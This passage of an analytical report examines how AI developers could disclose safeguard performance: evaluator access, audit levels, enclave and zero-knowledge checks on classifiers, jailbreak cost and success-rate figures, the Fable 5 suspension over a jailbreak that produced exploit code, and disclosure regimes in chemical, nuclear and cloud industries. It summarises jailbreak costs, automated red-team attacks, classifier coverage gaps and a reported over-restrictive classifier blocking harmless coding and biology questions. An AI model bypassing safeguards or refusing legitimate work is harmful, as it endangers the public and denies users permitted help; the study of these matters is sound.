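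The amount of access has also varied. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers with only the report can't be expected to find a problem it doesn't consider, such as the contractor gap in February. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Such a team can look for things the report leaves out and hear what the staff disagree about. The public has otherwise had to learn about these disagreements in odd ways, such as from Claude's published review of the August report, which revealed that raising the misalignment rating had been "genuinely contested inside the company".

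Closer access raises questions about independent oversight, as Abdullahi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. Reviewers who share an office and a chat system with the staff may come to see the company's problems as the staff do, and they have more to lose if the company ends the arrangement. METR's experience so far is mildly reassuring, since Anthropic gave it more access a few months after METR published a very critical review.

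A reviewer whom the developer pays also has a reason to be agreeable, but if nobody pays, few organisations can afford the work. A reviewer with many clients can risk losing one. Companies have reportedly considered banning evaluators from serving rival laboratories. This would protect the companies' secrets but leave each evaluator dependent on one developer, which Anthropic's own policy warns against.

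Anthropic also uses Accenture, a large consulting firm, as an evaluator. Accenture has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude, so it earns money when customers trust the product. It may still do careful technical work, but it would be a poor choice to write the public assessment of Claude's safety.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company depends on employees to answer questions honestly. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

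The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), Korbak was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

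The public can't tell from these statements what information the researchers shared or whether a reasonable policy prohibited it. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint, because a company that lets evaluators in still needs rules about what information can be shared outside it, and an employee can break those rules with good intentions. But whichever account is right, employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute involving an evaluator may become more cautious with the next evaluator. They might still answer direct questions but stop volunteering problems that the evaluator hasn't thought to ask about.

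Clear written rules would help both developers and evaluators. A developer could list the subjects that staff may always discuss with an approved evaluator, and let the evaluator publish that list. Anthropic's policy protects employees who report breaches of it from retaliation, and it forbids non-disparagement agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These protections don't clearly cover an employee who tells an evaluator too much in an ordinary conversation.

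### Levels of audit

An "audit" could mean anything from spending an afternoon reading a redacted document to working inside the company for a year. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of AI developers, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how thorough an audit is. At the lowest level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At the highest, they check the company continuously, with methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them.

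A label of this kind would tell readers how much an auditor had to take on trust. METR's March review, for example, relied on Anthropic's answers being true. METR compared them with public evidence and its own measurements, but it couldn't inspect the company's systems to see whether the scan of the training tasks had failed on 4% of them. An auditor at a higher level would want to check that figure against the logs.

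Even auditors who test a system intensively should ask for the company's own list of known weaknesses and report whether they received it. When a METR employee attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring, the vulnerabilities he or she found were less serious than the ones the company already knew about. thezvi at first took this as good news, then reconsidered. If the tester didn't know about the worse flaws, an audit based on that attack alone would have made the monitoring look stronger than it was.

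Some audits check whether a company followed its own rules. Roughly once a year, Anthropic has an outside party review whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The review could show that the company published its risk reports on time and sent them to the right people, but not that the risks were low, a question the policy explicitly excludes.

### Checking a safeguard without seeing its design

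Even a trustworthy auditor can leak secrets, so some researchers want to replace part of the trust with technology. The basic tool is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing the file changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. A developer could publish the fingerprint of its classifier without revealing anything about how it works.

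Suppose an auditor then wants to test that classifier without showing the developer the questions, because the developer could train on them. The developer also doesn't want to hand over the classifier. Both can load their material into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor designed to keep even the computer's owner from reading what is inside. The enclave runs the test and releases only the percentage of questions that got through and a signed statement giving the fingerprint of the classifier it tested.

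If the questions are a random sample of some larger set and none of the n questions gets through, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate for the whole set is below about 3/n. After 3,000 questions with no failures, that limit is 0.1%. But attackers don't choose their questions at random, and they change their approach after each refusal. A fixed list can't measure how long a skilled person would take to find a jailbreak, so an enclave test would supplement a red team without replacing it.

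OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, tried an enclave with the UK institute and Anthropic. They used a small, old public model and harmless data in place of real secrets, so the trial showed that the procedure works but not that it can handle a current model. Enclaves have also had security flaws, some of which an attacker with physical access to the machine can exploit. This is a risk for the auditor if the developer owns the machine.

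Another method, the zero-knowledge proof, relies on mathematics instead of sealed hardware. It lets a developer prove that it ran a particular calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers used in it. For example, the developer could prove that the classifier with the published fingerprint had checked a certain conversation. Producing these proofs takes a lot of extra computing. In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, far too slow for every message on a popular chatbot. Research continues, and Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists work on "provable inference", which generally means proving that a particular model produced a particular answer.

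A developer would need to supply proofs that the classifier ran for only a random sample of conversations. If the classifier had skipped 1% of all conversations, an auditor who demanded proofs for 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. But the auditor would need to choose from a complete list. During Anthropic's eleven-month gap, a sample taken only from the public app could have passed every time, because the unguarded conversations were on the contractors' platforms.

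To cover that case, every server able to run the main model would have to prove that it also runs the classifier. Apple already does something similar for privacy. It publishes fingerprints of the server software for its Private Cloud Compute service, and a customer's device sends data only to servers that can prove they are running that software. An AI developer would also need to account for every copy of the model's weights, including those its researchers use.

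| Method | What an outsider could confirm | What the outsider would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published fingerprint | The developer is using the same classifier that the auditor tested | The classifier works |
| Test in a secure enclave | The failure rate on the auditor's questions | The questions resemble real attacks, and nobody has tampered with the enclave |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The classifier checked a particular conversation | The auditor's sample included every channel |
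| Proof from every server | The classifier runs on every server the developer has listed | No unlisted server has a copy of the model |

These methods suit classifiers because a classifier is a computer program. The vetting of customers for exemptions is harder to check this way. A proof could show that an exempt customer's name was on an approved list, but an auditor would still have to read the application to judge whether Anthropic should have approved it.

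## Publishing test results and incidents without the design

Enclaves and cryptographic proofs need both an auditor and a willing developer. Companies could more simply publish how well their safeguards perform without revealing how they work. The risk calculation uses rates and durations, so readers would get many of the inputs for F, the chance that the safeguards fail, while rivals would learn very little about building a classifier.

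### What a company could measure

The table defines seven possible measures. The last three columns are judgements.

| Measure | Definition | What a reader learns about the remaining risk | What it gives away | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort to find a universal jailbreak | Hours or dollars that skilled testers need | How long the safeguards delay a capable attacker | Which company is easiest to attack | Weak testers need longer, and a new technique can make the figure obsolete |
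| Bounty payouts | Rewards offered and paid for jailbreaks | Roughly what outsiders found and chose to report | Almost nothing | Few payouts can mean strong safeguards or unattractive terms |
| Share of harmful requests blocked | Percentage of dangerous test requests that get no useful answer | How often a single attempt fails | Little, if the questions stay private | Easy questions raise it, and attackers can try again |
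| Time to fix | Days from the first report until the technique fails on every channel | How long a known jailbreak stays useful | How long attackers can expect one to last | A company can stop counting once it has blocked one wording |
| Coverage | Share of users, products and internal channels where a safeguard runs | Whether attackers might find an unguarded way in | That a gap exists, though not where | It omits channels that nobody remembered |
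| Exemptions | Number of people for whom the company lifts safeguards | How many accounts an attacker could steal or obtain | Little, without names | It doesn't reflect the quality of the vetting |
| Incidents | Failures of the safeguards outside planned tests | What has gone wrong in practice | The method, if publication comes before the repair | A company can count only what it notices |

Outsiders who have ordinary accounts and skilled testers can measure blocking rates and the effort needed to bypass the safeguards, but they depend on the company's records for repair times, coverage and exemptions.

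### Hours, dollars and bounties

The UK AI Security Institute records how long its own experts take to jailbreak AI models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of malicious request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours, and adds that every system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. In the spring of 2026, the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's then-newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

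The number of hours testers took to get past the safeguards helps readers estimate how long the safeguards would delay an attacker, which a safety case needs to show. But the number also depends heavily on the testers. When one system refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, the institute's team used its own software to send thousands of prompts until the system gave a recipe. A company that gave the same job to junior staff without such software might report many more hours for identical safeguards.

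A single figure for a whole model can mislead too. In a talk on the *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harms. A company could truthfully publish only the five-hour figure.

Dollar figures make it easier to compare companies. In July 2026 FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI reports that an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every field cost $58 to develop, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Finding a universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude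 Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by this method would cost more than $14,000.

Other testers did break GPT-5.6 Sol. Five days after FAR.AI published its results, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had obtained cyberattack help from the model. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security firm Penligent, the UK institute had found such jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. These findings are consistent with FAR.AI's results, because FAR.AI had warned that it assumed a low-effort attacker and that for some models an expert could find ten times as many universal jailbreaks. But the low prices are better evidence than the high ones, since a $58 jailbreak proves that a model is weak, while a $14,000 estimate only means that one method failed.

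Outsiders decide whether a bounty is worth their time. If nobody claimed a $45,000 reward, a reader might infer that finding a universal jailbreak costs more than that, but only if the best hackers had taken part. Total payouts are even harder to interpret. Gray Swan, the testing company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, has paid more than $1 million in prizes, but its contests have covered 147 models, so readers can't infer anything about a single model from the total.

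### The share of requests blocked

Gray Swan also publishes the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed against each model. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the rates are 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released a day later, they are 5.7% and 6.2%.

But attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker would probably succeed at least once in 50 attempts. At 5.7%, 12 attempts would be enough.

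A Gray Swan contest in November suggests that real attempts aren't independent. Over twelve days, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them, with rates ranging from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, so if every attempt had had the same 2.8% chance, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 did, with an average of 133 successes each. Some of the others may have barely tried, but a minority seem to have found methods that worked and reused them. Safeguards like these might stop most attackers completely and a few hardly at all, and nobody could tell that from the average rate.

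Published failure rates also depend on how testers define a failure. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results for 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, gave a forbidden answer to 44% of them. The closed frontier models all had rates below 16%, two of them below 1%. Oathout and colleagues want testers to agree on what counts as a violation before they start, because harmful code can closely resemble ordinary code. A company that chose its definition after seeing the results could improve its score without changing its safeguards.

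They also count it as a failure when a model refuses a legitimate request. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a similar index, which rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, so a model can't come top by refusing everything. The index combines four public evaluations with an adversarial test of the firm's own. Public questions let readers judge how hard a test is, but developers can train on them. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason, so its readers have to trust that the questions are hard enough. Evaluators therefore have to weigh secrecy against public scrutiny, as developers do on a larger scale.

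Readers also need to know whether the safeguards were on during testing. The testers disabled them for the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so the results can't be used to estimate F.

### Figures from the company's own records

A company could start timing a repair when a researcher sends a report, when staff read it, or when they confirm it. It could stop timing after blocking one wording or after blocking the whole technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers set repair timetables alone and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. Even a strictly defined repair time would leave out the time attackers spent using a jailbreak that nobody had reported.

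A developer can report high coverage despite a serious gap. Suppose Anthropic had handled 20 billion exchanges (an invented total) during the eleven months when classifiers were off for its contractors. The contractors accounted for 133 million, so the company could have reported that its classifiers covered more than 99% of exchanges. But an attacker who knew about the gap would have targeted it. The number of people who could reach an unguarded channel, about 50,000 in this case, would have been a much better warning.

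Incident counts depend on how hard a company looks. Anthropic would have counted none on its contractors' platforms during those eleven months, because the logs were off too. A company that improves its monitoring may see its count rise even as its products become safer. Readers could interpret the count better if the company said how it had learned of each incident. They could be fairly reassured if its own monitoring had caught nine out of ten, but much less so if it had learned of most of them from outsiders.

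### Who controls reports of jailbreaks

Outsiders find many jailbreaks, but developers decide much of what the public hears about them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting one. To report a jailbreak involving chemical or biological weapons, a researcher must get into a bounty programme, sign a confidentiality agreement, and submit findings to graders who use secret criteria. Both companies' agreements are broad, and OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

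A company can therefore announce that nobody won its top prize, while the testers who know how close they came have to stay silent. Some capable people never apply. On the forum Hacker News, most reactions to a biology bounty for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were critical, and one user interested in the area wrote that signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask". Many jailbreakers instead post their findings on X, where attackers can read them before the company has fixed anything.

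The developers also grade the severity of the findings they receive. In Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, they listen but dispute how serious a finding is. They have a motive to do so, since they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. Outside ratings don't necessarily reflect whether a developer does this. In summer 2026 a panel for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-.

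Google doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right way to deal with jailbreaks, because it expects repairs to take a long time and involve several disciplines, so it relies on reporting tools inside its products. Google has a point, since a typical software flaw is a mistake in particular lines of code, while a jailbreak exploits something a model learned from a vast amount of text, and blocking one version may leave similar ones working. Slow repairs are a reason to give a company more time before publication, but researchers still need somewhere to send the details. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's tools. They could mark an answer as unsafe with a thumbs-down button, but got no acknowledgement. They could also report unlawful content on a form, with no promise of action. Neither tool let them describe the method behind a jailbreak.

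### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to start with changes each can make alone. Confidentiality agreements would still cover harmful answers and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They could also warn governments and other affected companies. Developers would publish their criteria for severity and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. A company that overruled the expert would need approval from its leadership and would include these cases in its published totals. Reporting programmes would run all year instead of for a month or two at a time.

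Later, an independent clearing house would collect reports from users and researchers, verify their identities, and grade every jailbreak by one standard. It would tell all affected developers and the relevant governments at once, and give the developers a limited time to respond before the researcher could publish. After that period, it would publish statistics for each model, including how often people found jailbreaks, how severe they were, and how long repairs took. Participating companies would pay for the rewards.

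Software security has had something similar since 1988. The CERT Coordination Center, based at a software research institute, accepts reports of flaws, works with the affected vendors to fix them, and then publishes advisories. In July 2026 researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process, though its success depends on whether AI developers respond. Developers can already share jailbreaks privately under the agreement described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. The clearing house would open this exchange to outside researchers and publish statistics about it.

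The clearing house would also take grading away from the companies and measure repair times the same way for all of them. This would help anyone estimating F. But a model could have a clean record only because few researchers bother to attack it, so the clearing house would have to publish some measure of researchers' effort too. Holding working jailbreaks for many models would make it a target for thieves. And it probably wouldn't have learned about Anthropic's contractor gap, because nobody needed a jailbreak to use that channel.

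### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had also warned that narrower jailbreaks would exist. An outsider could conclude from these results that a universal jailbreak was hard to find, but couldn't tell how many narrower ones the testers had found.

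Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June issued an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer.

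Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, saying that someone had essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that it had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company said that other public models could find them too, but outsiders could not check this without the prompts and the code.

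Accounts of the finding also varied. On 12 June Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities. On 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it also mentioned the exploit code. According to the news article *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the Amazon researchers had obtained information about how to conduct a cyberattack. These descriptions could all be accurate, but each would lead a reader to judge the danger quite differently.

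The government's reasoning is harder to reconstruct. The order cited national security. On 26 June officials allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic of "significant progress" and the company's commitment to work on standards for security assessments. The letter gives some idea of how the talks went, but doesn't explain what had alarmed officials. They may have had information they couldn't publish, and may also have reasoned that a safeguard which fails on a small request could fail on a dangerous one.

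Anthropic answers that last worry with what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them reaches only those requests. Anthropic believes every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June was this minor. Outsiders can follow this argument, but to test it they would need to try the same technique on clearly dangerous requests.

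By 30 June, when the government lifted the controls, Anthropic had published the results of trying to reproduce the exploit demonstration with at least eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and two from OpenAI. It reported that all of them succeeded. Anyone with the Amazon report could check this claim by repeating the comparison.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Because that figure covers only one technique, it hardly changes an estimate of F for attackers who would use a different one. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. After Fable 5 returned on 1 July, some users complained that it restricted coding tasks and blocked basic biology questions. If Anthropic was right that the Amazon finding was harmless, users put up with these restrictions for very little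 extra safety.

Anthropic reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The center belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so this is good evidence that the original safeguards were not unusually weak. But Anthropic gave no testing hours or failure rates. Outsiders did learn that it could produce a new classifier within 18 days of the order, though it probably worked faster than usual because its best product was offline.

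### A common scale for severity

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what Fable's cybersecurity classifiers should block and allow. They should always block ransomware and other malware, and they should block penetration testing and exploit development until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find counts as low-risk, though the classifiers still block a large share of these requests as part of the safety margin. They should allow debugging and secure coding.

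With this list, outsiders can decide what counts as a failure, and attackers learn little beyond the general topics. The list also complicates Anthropic's account of June, which described the Amazon finding as routine defensive work. Exploit development is on the company's high-risk list, and the model had produced one exploit demonstration. Anthropic could reply that the demonstration wasn't dangerous because any small model could write it, but that is an argument about severity, which the industry had no agreed way to measure.

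Software security has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to rate flaws. The scale that Anthropic and its partners drafted is an equivalent for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four questions:

- Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models?
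- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily could an attacker obtain the technique?

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which graders can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, graders stop scoring and assign the jailbreak CJS-0. The Amazon finding would presumably get that rating on Anthropic's account of it. The government and the company could then have argued about one factual question, whether other models could do the same thing, and a neutral tester could have answered it in a few days.

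In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, Ferreira (2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum has since proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. If its members published how many jailbreaks were rated at each level, readers could begin to compare companies. But Anthropic's draft would distort the comparison because the developer could still assign the initial scores itself, and the rule against lowering a level doesn't help if those scores are too low.

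Secrecy also reduces the rating. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, while the same technique on a public forum gets the maximum. This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, because fewer attackers can use a secret technique. In published totals, however, a company with strict confidentiality agreements would appear to have less severe jailbreaks than a company with equally good safeguards that lets researchers talk.

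The standard of comparison also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of someone jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, this would have been a severe jailbreak. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour would score zero. A company's average severity could therefore fall from one year to the next because its rivals' models had improved, even if its own safeguards had not changed.

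## How chemical plants, nuclear plants and cloud companies divide disclosure

Chemical plants, nuclear plants and cloud companies also have to tell outsiders about a danger without helping someone exploit it. In each field the public gets some of the information and a smaller group gets the rest, but the fields differ in what they restrict and who decides.

### Worst-case accidents at chemical plants

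After a gas leak killed more than 3,000 people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, and several large accidents followed in the United States, Congress amended the Clean Air Act. Since 1999, American plants with large stocks of dangerous chemicals have had to file risk management plans that describe how they prevent accidents and what could happen to their surroundings if prevention failed. Each plan's worst-case scenario shows how far a toxic cloud or explosion could do serious harm and how many people live within that distance. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose to rely partly on publishing these plans instead of prescribing new safety measures, as its *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure* (2000) explains.

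The EPA first planned to put everything online, including the scenarios. The FBI and others objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for the plant whose destruction would do the most harm. The EPA kept the scenarios off its website, but freedom-of-information law might still have forced it to release them electronically. The U.S. Congress prevented this with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999). Officials who wilfully disclose the scenarios can be fined up to $1 million a year but not imprisoned. Plants may still publish their own scenarios.

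The act also required two studies before the government wrote permanent rules. The Department of Justice studied whether posting the scenarios would increase the risk of terrorism, and concluded that it would. The EPA studied whether disclosure would prevent accidents. Plants had reported about 1,900 serious accidents in five years, with 33 deaths and 8,300 injuries, and the EPA expected disclosure to reduce accidents significantly. Its main evidence came from a public register of factories' toxic emissions. Reported emissions had fallen 43% since 1988 while industrial production rose 28%, and factories that the press singled out had cut theirs more than others. Critics attributed the fall to economics and other regulations, and pointed out that the register covers routine emissions, not hypothetical accidents. The register is suggestive evidence at best, because a factory can measure its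 emissions every year but can't easily tell whether a rare disaster has become less likely.

Neither study estimated the number of lives saved or lost. In the final rule on access, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), the Department of Justice and EPA argued that posting the scenarios would help terrorists immediately, while public pressure would take time to make plants safer. One critic replied that the same reasoning would justify hiding baseball schedules and stadium capacities. The agencies answered that a chemical plant, unlike a stadium, can itself become a weapon.

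The Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000) sets out the compromise, which was still in force in August 2026. Anyone with government photo identification can visit a federal reading room and read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month located anywhere in the country, as well as those for plants that threaten the area where they live or work. They may take notes but not make copies. People can also use an online tool to check whether an address might be within range of an accident. Government officials can get the scenarios for official use, and approved researchers can get them but may not pass them on.

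The rule also lets the EPA post some details online, including the safety systems that each scenario takes into account, but not the distances or populations. AI companies do nearly the reverse: they discuss dangerous capabilities fairly openly but withhold details of the safeguards. Chemical plants can be more open about safeguards partly because the plans mainly concern accidents. Publishing the details of a wall around a tank doesn't make it any less able to contain an accidental spill, whereas an attacker who learns the details of a classifier can adapt to it.

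Hardly anyone uses the reading rooms. EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*, a filing from 2025, counts 36 visits in 2022–2024 at the Washington headquarters, where most visits take place. The state and local agencies that EPA had contacted earlier had recorded no visits, though local agencies don't have to keep records. In 2000 EPA had already warned that people rarely ask for data on paper and that the fines were making officials afraid to share it. Some critics thought the rule too loose. Logomasini argued in *Internet, EPA and Terrorism* that it might well ensure the scenarios ended up online. The agencies had considered the risk that visitors would post their notes, but thought handwritten notes would be less credible than government documents and slow to turn into a database.

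It is hard to tell whether the restrictions have prevented any attacks. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to loosen several safety rules, cites a database that lists no terrorist attacks on North American process industries after the 1970s, excluding transport and pipelines. But that period includes two decades before the restrictions existed, so the absence of attacks after they were introduced isn't good evidence that they worked.

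The government has repeatedly changed the rules on public access to the less sensitive parts of the plans. In 2017 the EPA required plants to share hazard information with anyone who asked. It repealed that rule in 2019 and restored it in 2024 for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles. The agency also launched an online data tool, then took it down in April 2025. In February 2026 it proposed making the tool permanent, but without its map and with searches only by county or plant name. Under the proposal, plants would no longer have to answer requests. The EPA also asked for comments on scrapping the tool, although it knew of no new data linking disclosure to attacks.

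In *Proposed Rule Doesn’t Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, Chernila and Pacenza (2026) object that the security argument relies on the Justice Department's study from 2000. They calculate that sharing information costs an average of $1,112 per plant per year. When a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, exploded in March 2026, its plan was offline, which they say left neighbours and first responders without access. This complaint is stronger for the neighbours, since emergency officials can request plans from the EPA.

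### Security weaknesses at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects American nuclear plants for weaknesses that could lead to accidents or help attackers. It publishes its safety findings in detail, so anyone can read which pump failed and why. It rates the significance of each finding by colour, from green for very low through white and yellow to red.

The commission used to publish much of its security work too. It reconsidered after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2004 it stopped publishing security findings. In 2006 it resumed some disclosure by releasing the cover letters of its security inspection reports. These letters show whether inspectors found a weakness and usually whether the plant corrected it, or put temporary protection in place, before they left. For a more serious weakness, the public learns that it was worse than green but not what it was.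 Only people who have passed a background check and need the details for their work can read the full report.

Congress also gets a yearly report, in a secret version and a public one, on the mock attacks that the commission must stage at each plant at least once every three years. The commission decides what to withhold, under a law on "safeguards information", so a plant's owner can't hide an embarrassing finding by calling it sensitive.

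Publicity has sometimes improved nuclear security. In the 1990s, mock attacks exposed serious weaknesses at nearly half the plants tested. The commission ended the programme in 1998 but revived it after the official in charge objected and newspapers reported the decision. In 2007, when security findings were mostly secret, a guard at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania filmed colleagues asleep on duty. The commission had received a tip months earlier but referred it to the plant's owner, which did not confirm the report. The commission sent a special inspection team after a television station obtained the video.

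Neither case shows that publishing detailed findings would be safe. The newspapers could show that the tests mattered without printing a route past the guards, and the video exposed a weakness that the owner could fix quickly. The public also has no way to tell whether secrecy has stopped an attack. Watchdog groups such as the Project On Government Oversight have argued that secrecy protects plant owners from criticism. They also objected when Wackenhut, which guarded nearly half of the plants, was hired to supply the mock attackers. Because the detailed results were secret, outsiders couldn't judge whether the tests were fair.

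Openness about safety also has limits, because it can't reveal problems that nobody has noticed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel. The plant's public ratings had been good because inspectors had not noticed the corrosion, much as Anthropic had not noticed its contractor gap.

### Audit reports at cloud companies

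A hospital that stores patient records on Amazon's or Google's computers can't normally send its own inspectors to the data centre. It relies instead on a SOC 2 report, for which an accounting firm examines the cloud company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing.

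In a Type 1 report, an auditor assesses the design of a company's controls on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. For example, the auditor might choose 25 employees who had left and check that the company promptly closed their accounts. If two accounts stayed open too long, the report lists this as an exception, often with the company's explanation.

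Cloud companies usually show this report only to customers and prospective customers who agree to keep it confidential. Everyone else can read a SOC 3 report, if the company publishes one. It gives the auditor's opinion, a statement by management and a short description of the system, but leaves out the tests and their results. A reader of the SOC 3 report therefore can't distinguish a company with no exceptions from one with several that were too minor to change the auditor's opinion.

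In a SOC 2 audit, the company chooses the auditor, pays the fee, defines the system under audit and designs most of the controls. It can also leave out a subcontractor's controls, as long as it notes the omission in the report. These choices matter because attackers can get in through systems the audit didn't cover. In January 2022, attackers got into the systems of Okta, which manages logins for other companies, through the computer of a contractor's support engineer. Okta had SOC 2 reports, but an audit of its own controls would not necessarily have covered that computer.

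Many large buyers demand a SOC 2 report before they sign a contract, so the reports inform some decisions. It is much less clear whether they prevent breaches. Careful companies may be more likely both to get audited and to avoid breaches, and because the reports are confidential, researchers can't easily check whether the exceptions auditors report predict later failures. Critics complain that some companies treat the audit as a formality, and that competition for clients gives auditors a reason to be quick and agreeable.

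### How well the comparison fits AI safeguards

| Field | What everyone can see | What a smaller group can see | Who draws the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | Safety systems in the scenarios, and whether an address might be in range | Distances and populations, for officials and reading-room visitors | Congress, the EPA and the Justice Department |
| Nuclear security | Whether inspectors found a weakness and whether the plant dealt with it | The weakness itself, for people with a background check and a need to know | The NRC |
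| Cloud computing | The auditor's opinion and a short description | Each test and exception, for customers who promise confidentiality | The company, within the accountants' rules |
| Anthropic's risk reports | The verdict and much of the argument | A nearly complete text, for outside reviewers and some staff | The company |

The nuclear cover letters are a useful precedent for disclosing incidents such as the one Anthropic removed from its August report. They show that a regulator can disclose that a weakness existed, roughly how serious it was and whether it was fixed, without describing the weakness itself. The SOC reports are a good precedent for disclosing what an audit covered. An AI auditor could likewise be required to name any known channels that the audit left out.

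Judging by the reading rooms, few ordinary people would travel to see redacted passages if AI companies offered them for supervised reading. Even a few visits could be valuable if the visitors were specialists who were free to publish their conclusions, but that would be closer to external review than to public access.

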